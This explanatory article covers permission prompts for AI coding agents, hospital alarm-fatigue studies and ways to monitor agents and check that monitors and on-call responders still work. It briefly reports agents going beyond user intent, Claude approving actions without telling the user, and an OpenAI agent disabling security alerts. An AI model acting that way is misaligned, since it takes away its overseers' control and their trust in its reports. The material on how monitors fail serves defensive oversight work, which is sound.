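The 64 to 72 percent range shouldn't guide a real product either. About two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, whereas most commands in ordinary coding are probably harmless, so a decent guard could allow a much larger share. The labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe and another labeled only 45 safe.

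### Ways to ask less often

Limits on what the agent can reach make some prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox reduced prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. Claude Code can run commands freely inside the sandbox, but it can change files only in permitted folders and connect only to approved servers. Both limits matter because an agent with free network access could send out a password file, and an agent that could change any file might alter the system to escape the network limit. If the agent tries to go outside the sandbox, the user still gets a prompt.

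With sandboxing, a user who would have seen 100 prompts would therefore see 16, though Anthropic doesn't report whether people read those more carefully. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs wider network access breaks the isolation. A sandboxed agent can still ruin the files it has permission to change.

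Another remedy is to approve a whole class of actions at once. A user might allow Claude Code to run a code formatter without asking, which removes many dull prompts at little risk. But a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic found that about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules were this broad. Users with such rules no longer see each action before it runs, and they may not realise how many kinds of action they have approved.

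Software can also infer what a user would allow from her past decisions, and *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents. In its evaluation, the system checked in less often with a simulated user who had approved 19 of 20 changes. It stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans but still asked about security-sensitive files. However, a user who approves changes without reading them leaves the same record as one who reads them and is satisfied. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of prompts, so a system that treats a 95 percent approval rate as a sign of trust could check in even less with users who approve by reflex.

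An expiry date limits how long a mistaken approval can do damage. If permission to delete test files ends with the task, the agent can't use it next week in a folder that now holds customer data. A badly chosen expiry can do more harm than a badly chosen cooldown, because a remembered approval lets the agent act. A short expiry brings back many of the prompts, and a long one may outlast the user's memory of what she allowed. Neither helps if the situation changes an hour after she approves, so the approval should also name the folder or server it covers.

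A classifier can instead decide which actions are risky. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter screens each action that the standing rules don't allow, and a slower check reviews the actions it flags. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the slower check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method. The user gets a prompt only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

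But adding the slower check raised the miss rate. The complete system missed 17 percent of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6 percent for the fast filter alone. There were only 52 such cases, so the complete system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

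A classifier can also miss what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases where auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command ran a deployment tool that also overwrote the program's source code, and the other deleted three database tables. A person who saw only the command's name would probably have approved it in either case. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and showing the approver its effects, such as a database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver in the paper was an AI model, but a short list of effects should also help a person. It will be less useful for actions that a sandbox can't fully imitate, such as a change to a live service.

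Automatic review also makes it harder for the user to know which decisions are still hers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents and found that Claude sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user, even when she had selected "Needs approval". In the paper's example, the action was creating an email draft, which is fairly harmless. But a user who believes she is approving everything has little reason to check afterwards.

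A developer can combine these remedies according to how easily the user could undo an action. A sandbox and a few narrow rules can cover routine work, and a classifier can check most of what remains. For changes to important production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions. A user is more likely to read the prompts for these changes if she sees few others. For changes she can reverse, Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing her all the changes together, so that one careful review replaces dozens of interruptions.

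## Checking that people still respond and monitors are still on

A team that has tightened its paging rules and grouped its alerts will soon see fewer pages. It then has to find out whether people respond better to the pages that remain, and whether that prevents any harm. Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms for much longer than AI developers have, but most of their studies measure little besides the number of alarms.

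### Whether reducing alarms works

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes a change to the heart monitor settings on a cardiology unit at Boston Medical Center. Many heart-rate alarms had been low-level warnings that reset themselves. The hospital adjusted the heart-rate limits and turned these warnings into crisis alarms, which a nurse had to look at and act on every time. Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

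The evidence that nurses responded better is much weaker. Staff were more satisfied, but that doesn't show how quickly they reached a patient in trouble. The team reported no adverse events from missed heart problems, and emergency calls for patients who had stopped breathing or lost their pulse fell by half. But a single unit has few such emergencies, and the team compared the unit with its own past, so the fall could be due to chance or to some other change there.

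*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide and other colleagues, 2018) reports a stronger test, a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups at random instead of individuals. In four of eight units at a children's hospital, staff began using their safety huddles (short team meetings) to discuss the patients with the most alarms and how to reduce those alarms. These units had only two fewer alarms per patient per day than the other four, and the true effect could plausibly have been anything from seven fewer to six more.

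Patients whose alarms were discussed in a huddle had 97 fewer alarms a day afterwards than patients whose alarms were not. But the huddles covered fewer than one patient per unit per day, too few to change the total. The patients were also not chosen at random, and a patient with unusually many alarms one day may well have fewer the next, even without a huddle. The trial measured alarm rates and how well the units carried out the huddles, but not whether nurses responded faster or fewer children came to harm.

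The wider literature has the same gap. Paine and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions to Reduce Alarm Frequency*, found 32 studies, only eight of which tested a way to reduce alarms. They judged wider alarm limits, short delays and fresh electrodes or wires promising but unproven. Most of the eight studies made several changes at once, so it is hard to tell which worked. Two of the other studies linked heavy exposure to alarms with slower responses by nurses. This suggests that fewer alarms would help, but neither study tested this.

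Later studies are mixed. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of work in intensive care, describes a study by Clemenson and Tellson in which adjusting heart and breathing rate limits by 15 percent cut non-actionable alarms by 43 percent "without compromising patient safety". That is encouraging, but small studies can easily miss rare harms. If a hospital changes its alarms and sees no harm among 500 patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 170.

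The same review reports that a training programme significantly reduced alarm fatigue. However, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, concluded that new default settings combined with training for nurses were not enough. Part of the difficulty may be that staff with alarm fatigue don't use the remedies they have. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, note that nurses may not adjust alarms to individual patients because they are busy and already have alarm fatigue.

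Drug-ordering software has also improved modestly. PSNet describes a programme for primary care doctors in the US Veterans Affairs system that achieved a small but meaningful reduction in alerts, and adds that experts have not agreed on the best approach. Developers also have a reason to leave alerts on, because they fear liability if a patient is harmed after they remove a warning.

No trial appears to have measured whether staff stopped disabling alarms once there were fewer of them. The idea that better paging keeps monitors switched on therefore rests on the operator's calculation and on cases such as Guam. An AI developer could test it fairly easily because its software can record every time someone silences an alert, whereas a hospital might have to send someone to inspect the monitors.

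### The measures to keep

Paging software records the time of every page and acknowledgement, so a team can compare its responses from month to month. TechTarget's *5 ways to achieve rapid IT incident resolution* lists the mean time to acknowledge and the number of alerts per support worker as figures to track. Both can improve while the monitoring gets worse, so a team needs to track several other figures too.

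| Measure | What a change suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per shift | A fall suggests better filtering or grouping | A silence or a broken monitor also lowers it, and an average can hide one terrible night |
| Pages per incident | A rise suggests that grouping has stopped working | A key that is too broad keeps it low by merging separate problems |
| Share of pages that led to action | A fall suggests more false or nuisance alarms | It also falls when people ignore real problems |
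| Time to acknowledge | A rise suggests fatigue or overwork | It leaves out pages that nobody acknowledged |
| Time to first real step | A rise suggests that people acknowledge pages and then put them off | Opening a log may count as a step even if nobody reads it |
| Share acknowledged within seconds | A rise suggests that people press the button without reading | An engineer already working on the problem may also be this quick |
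| Active silences and their age | More silences, or older ones, suggest that people are avoiding a rule | Renewing a silence may reset its age, and a muted phone never appears on the list |

Unanswered pages can badly distort the reported response time. If engineers acknowledge 80 of 100 pages with a median time of three minutes and never acknowledge the other 20, the monthly report will still show three minutes. The share of all pages acknowledged within five minutes is a better measure, because every unanswered page lowers it.

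A real step is one the engineer would take only after engaging with the page, such as revoking a password, pausing a run or asking the agent's owner what it was doing. The gap between acknowledgement and that step is often more informative than either time alone. An engineer who acknowledges a page in four seconds and revokes the password two minutes later is responding well, but one who acknowledges it just as fast and then does nothing for an hour has probably gone back to sleep.

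The share of pages that led to action is a flawed measure of a monitor's precision because it depends on how people respond. If an engineer wrongly dismisses real problems, the monitor looks less precise than it is. Her team may then raise the alert threshold, which hides more real problems. To guard against this, someone else can re-examine a random sample of the pages that led to no action, without seeing the first engineer's explanation.

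These figures also become less reliable if managers use them to rank people. An engineer whose bonus depends on how quickly she acknowledges alerts can improve her time by pressing the button sooner, without paying attention to the alert.

Besides tracking numbers, a team needs to discuss individual alerts. In Help Net Security's *The uptime questions every engineering leader should ask this week* (2026), Mattias Geniar, the chief technology officer of the monitoring company Oh Dear, describes a rule at a hosting company where he used to work. Every Monday the whole team went through the past week's alerts, urgent or not, and asked whether each one was useful, whether it needed action and whether its severity was right. The aim was to reduce notifications outside office hours by catching early signs of trouble during the day. An AI safety team could do the same, but it should also check its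 silences and any rules that have not fired for months, because a review of past alerts won't reveal missing ones.

### A month that looks like an improvement

The figures in this example are invented. A team has two on-call shifts a day, and its noisiest rule pages someone when an agent connects to an unfamiliar address. Each page concerns a separate incident. After two weeks, a tired engineer silences the rule and sets no end date. The last column shows what the figures would have been if the team had instead fixed the rule, removing 50 of its false alarms without missing any real problems.

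| | Weeks 1 and 2 | Weeks 3 and 4, rule silenced | Weeks 3 and 4, rule repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents flagged by the connection rule | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Pages from the connection rule | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Pages from all other rules | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Pages per shift | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Pages that led to action | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Share that led to action | 21% | 50% | 53% |
| Median time to acknowledge | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
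| Active silences at the end | 0 | 1, aged 14 days | 0 |

Silencing looks almost as good as repairing on three of the usual measures. Pages per shift fall by more than two-thirds, the share that leads to action more than doubles, and people acknowledge pages twice as fast. Some of this improvement is real, since the engineers are getting more sleep and may well be paying more attention to the other 24 pages.

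In the first two weeks, six of the connection rule's 60 pages led to action. If each of the next 60 incidents also had a one-in-ten chance of needing action, the chance that none of them did is about 0.2 percent. The silence has therefore almost certainly hidden at least one incident that needed action, and probably about six.

The number of pages that led to action falls from 18 to 12, but the team can't rely on noticing the drop. If the real rate were still 18 a fortnight, chance alone would produce 12 or fewer about 9 percent of the time. The flags and the list of silences are much clearer evidence. They show that the rule is still flagging 60 incidents but paging nobody because of the one active silence.

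A manager who sees only monthly totals would find the problem even harder to spot. If the whole previous month was like the first fortnight, then pages fell from 168 to 108 this month and the share that led to action rose from 21 to 28 percent, which would look like steady progress.

### Noticing when a monitor stops

A crashed monitor sends no pages, so a team needs a separate service that pages someone when the monitor stops sending a regular signal, often called a heartbeat. The service should not share a server, network or paging account with the monitor, or one failure could disable both.

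Choosing how long to wait before paging someone involves a trade-off like the one for cooldowns. Suppose the monitor sends a signal every minute, and one signal in 100 gets lost at random. If the service pages someone whenever a single signal is missing, it will send about 14 false pages a day. If it waits for two missing signals in a row, it will send about one a week, and if it waits for three, about one every two years. Waiting for three signals instead of one delays a real page by only two minutes. A network fault often loses several signals together, so the team should expect more false pages than this and check the figure against its own records.

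If a small program next to the monitor sends the signal, it may continue while the monitor is stuck. A better signal begins as a harmless test flag that the monitor has to detect, group and send to the outside service like any other. This test can still pass when the monitor is reading only some of the agents' activity, as happened with part of OpenAI's Codex traffic. To catch that, the team can compare the number of sessions that ran with the number the monitor reviewed and raise an alert if they differ.

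### Planting incidents

A heartbeat doesn't show whether the monitor would recognise real misbehaviour. GitLab (2026), which makes a platform for software developers, tests its detection rules by simulating attacks on its own systems every week. Its security engineers worried that rules for serious but rare events might break without anyone noticing, for example if another team changed the format of a log.

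GitLab's framework runs the tests at random times in the week, so they are hard to tell from real threats. Before each test, it sends the alert-routing software a list of the alerts that the test should trigger. It then does something suspicious in a staging environment (a copy of the system used for testing), such as resetting an administrator's password, and checks that the alert gets all the way through. GitLab prefers this to feeding fake records into the detection software, because fake records skip the delivery of real logs to that software, a step that often fails.

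These checks end at the routing software and the team's dashboards, so a test can pass while the engineer's phone is on silent. Testing people as well requires a planted incident that pages the on-call engineer without revealing that it is a test. For example, an AI developer could have a harmless agent in an isolated environment try to contact an outside address that the developer controls. The test passes only if the engineer takes a suitable first step, such as pausing the agent.

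When the team sends a test page, someone who knows it is a test should be ready to call it off before the responder shuts down anything important. The team should also leave test pages out of its usual measures, since a few successful tests could noticeably raise the share of pages that led to action.

An August 2026 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes two tests in which it sent a *red team*, people who imitate real attackers, against critical infrastructure organisations at their request. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that at the first organisation, the attackers took over several workstations and gained wider privileges, and the security operations centre never flagged them. The second organisation caught and isolated the first attempt.

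The first organisation's software had raised alerts, but IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* reports that the organisation's analysts had alert fatigue because ordinary business activity triggered so many false or low-value alerts. They closed an alert triggered by the red team as a false positive because nobody could work out who owned the affected server. The analysts' monthly figures would have counted it as a false alarm. The second organisation, which works in the water sector, took up to 20 minutes to contain the threat.

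Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told IT Pro that the two organisations faced comparable attacks and triggered similar alerts. The volume of other alerts could plausibly explain why one team did better, but so could other differences between the organisations. For example, the better team had also learned what normal activity on its servers looked like, and fewer alerts would not have taught the other team that.

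A few planted tests give only a rough idea of how people respond. If responders pass ten out of ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would take about 30 passes in a row. At one test a week, that is more than half a year, and by then the people and the software may have changed. A failed test is much more informative, because the team can trace where the page got lost and fix the problem.

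Running tests more often would answer the question sooner, but every planted page at 3 a.m. is another nuisance alarm. An engineer who gets mostly test pages may also assume that a real one is a test. A team could run most of its tests during the day, mainly to check the software, and a few on nights and weekends, when tired people are most likely to miss a page.

### Replaying old incidents

Replay takes less effort and doesn't wake anyone. A team can use it to try out a new grouping key or cooldown, and should also use it to test the whole chain, from the monitor to the silences, after every significant change.

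In the invented month above, replaying the six incidents that the connection rule caught in the first two weeks would have shown at once that none of them would now page anyone. The replay has to include the paging rules, because a test of the monitor alone would still flag all six and the monitor would appear to be working perfectly.

This test, like OpenAI's replay of its July breach, is easier than a new kind of misbehaviour would be. Planted incidents can be more varied, especially if someone who didn't build the monitor designs them.

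### Rules for silences

An engineer sometimes needs to silence a rule quickly, for instance when a faulty update makes every agent trigger it. But a temporary measure can stay in place for years, as one did at Guam, so a silence should record a few things before it takes effect:

- **An owner.** This is a named person who has to deal with the underlying fault. If she leaves the team, someone else takes over the silence or it ends.
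- **A reason.** "Too noisy" is not enough. "The new update server is missing from the list of permitted addresses" tells a colleague what to repair and when the silence will no longer be needed.
- **An expiry.** The default might be the end of the shift. Anyone who renews the silence should have to give a reason again, and the software should count its age from the day it first began.
- **Notice to a second person.** That person should preferably be someone the pages don't wake, since she has less to gain from the quiet.

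Telling people about a silence may achieve little by itself, since even the change at Guam had official approval. The message should include how many alerts of each severity the silence would have stopped in the past month, and how many of those led to action. In the invented example, a colleague might have objected after reading "60 pages, 6 of which led to action".

A team could also require the second person's approval, which is sensible in the daytime for rules about the most serious events. But if an engineer has to find an approver at three in the morning while her phone rings every minute, she may mute the phone. That would stop every other page too, and nothing would record it. It is safer to let her silence the narrow pattern immediately for an hour or two and require approval for anything longer.

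When a silence or cooldown ends, the software should send the owner a summary of the alerts it held back. Raising a threshold or disabling a rule can also hide alerts, so those changes belong on the same list as silences, with the same details.

AI agents can also turn notifications off. In October 2026, The Vanguard USA reported that an OpenAI agent had disabled security alerts. Agents should therefore have no permission to silence alerts or change where they go, and any attempt to do so should trigger an alert through a channel the agents can't reach.

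### The October 2026 US practices

US agencies now recommend some of these checks. On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It calls these agents "super intelligence" agents because the Trump administration uses that term for AI.

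The practices cover *control incidents*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. They also cover near-misses, which could foreseeably have become control incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set criteria and severity scores for both in advance, and to run drills that include detection and response. The document lists severity scores as an area for future work, so for now companies may rate the same incident differently.

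An agent may interfere with the monitors watching it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* therefore advises organisations to keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, and to treat the text a monitor reads as a possible attack on the monitor. It also recommends having red teams test the monitors and placing *canaries*, which reveal when an agent has gone beyond its permitted area. A canary might be a fake password that no legitimate task requires. An alert about its use should be far less likely to be a false alarm than one about unusual behaviour, so it is a good candidate for paging someone.

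NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding in advance how to respond to defined scenarios and using software to enforce that policy automatically. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour by agents. If a monitor's heartbeat went missing, the software could then stop the agents as well as page an engineer.

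Participants at an earlier NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This is another reason to automate the first step. The practices still call for humans to verify the key facts of an incident, National Law Review reports, and they also recommend cross-checks by models from outside the agent's model family.

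Before restarting the agents, organisations should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A company could also test the people on call by sending a practice page during a night shift and recording how long it takes someone to pause the agent.
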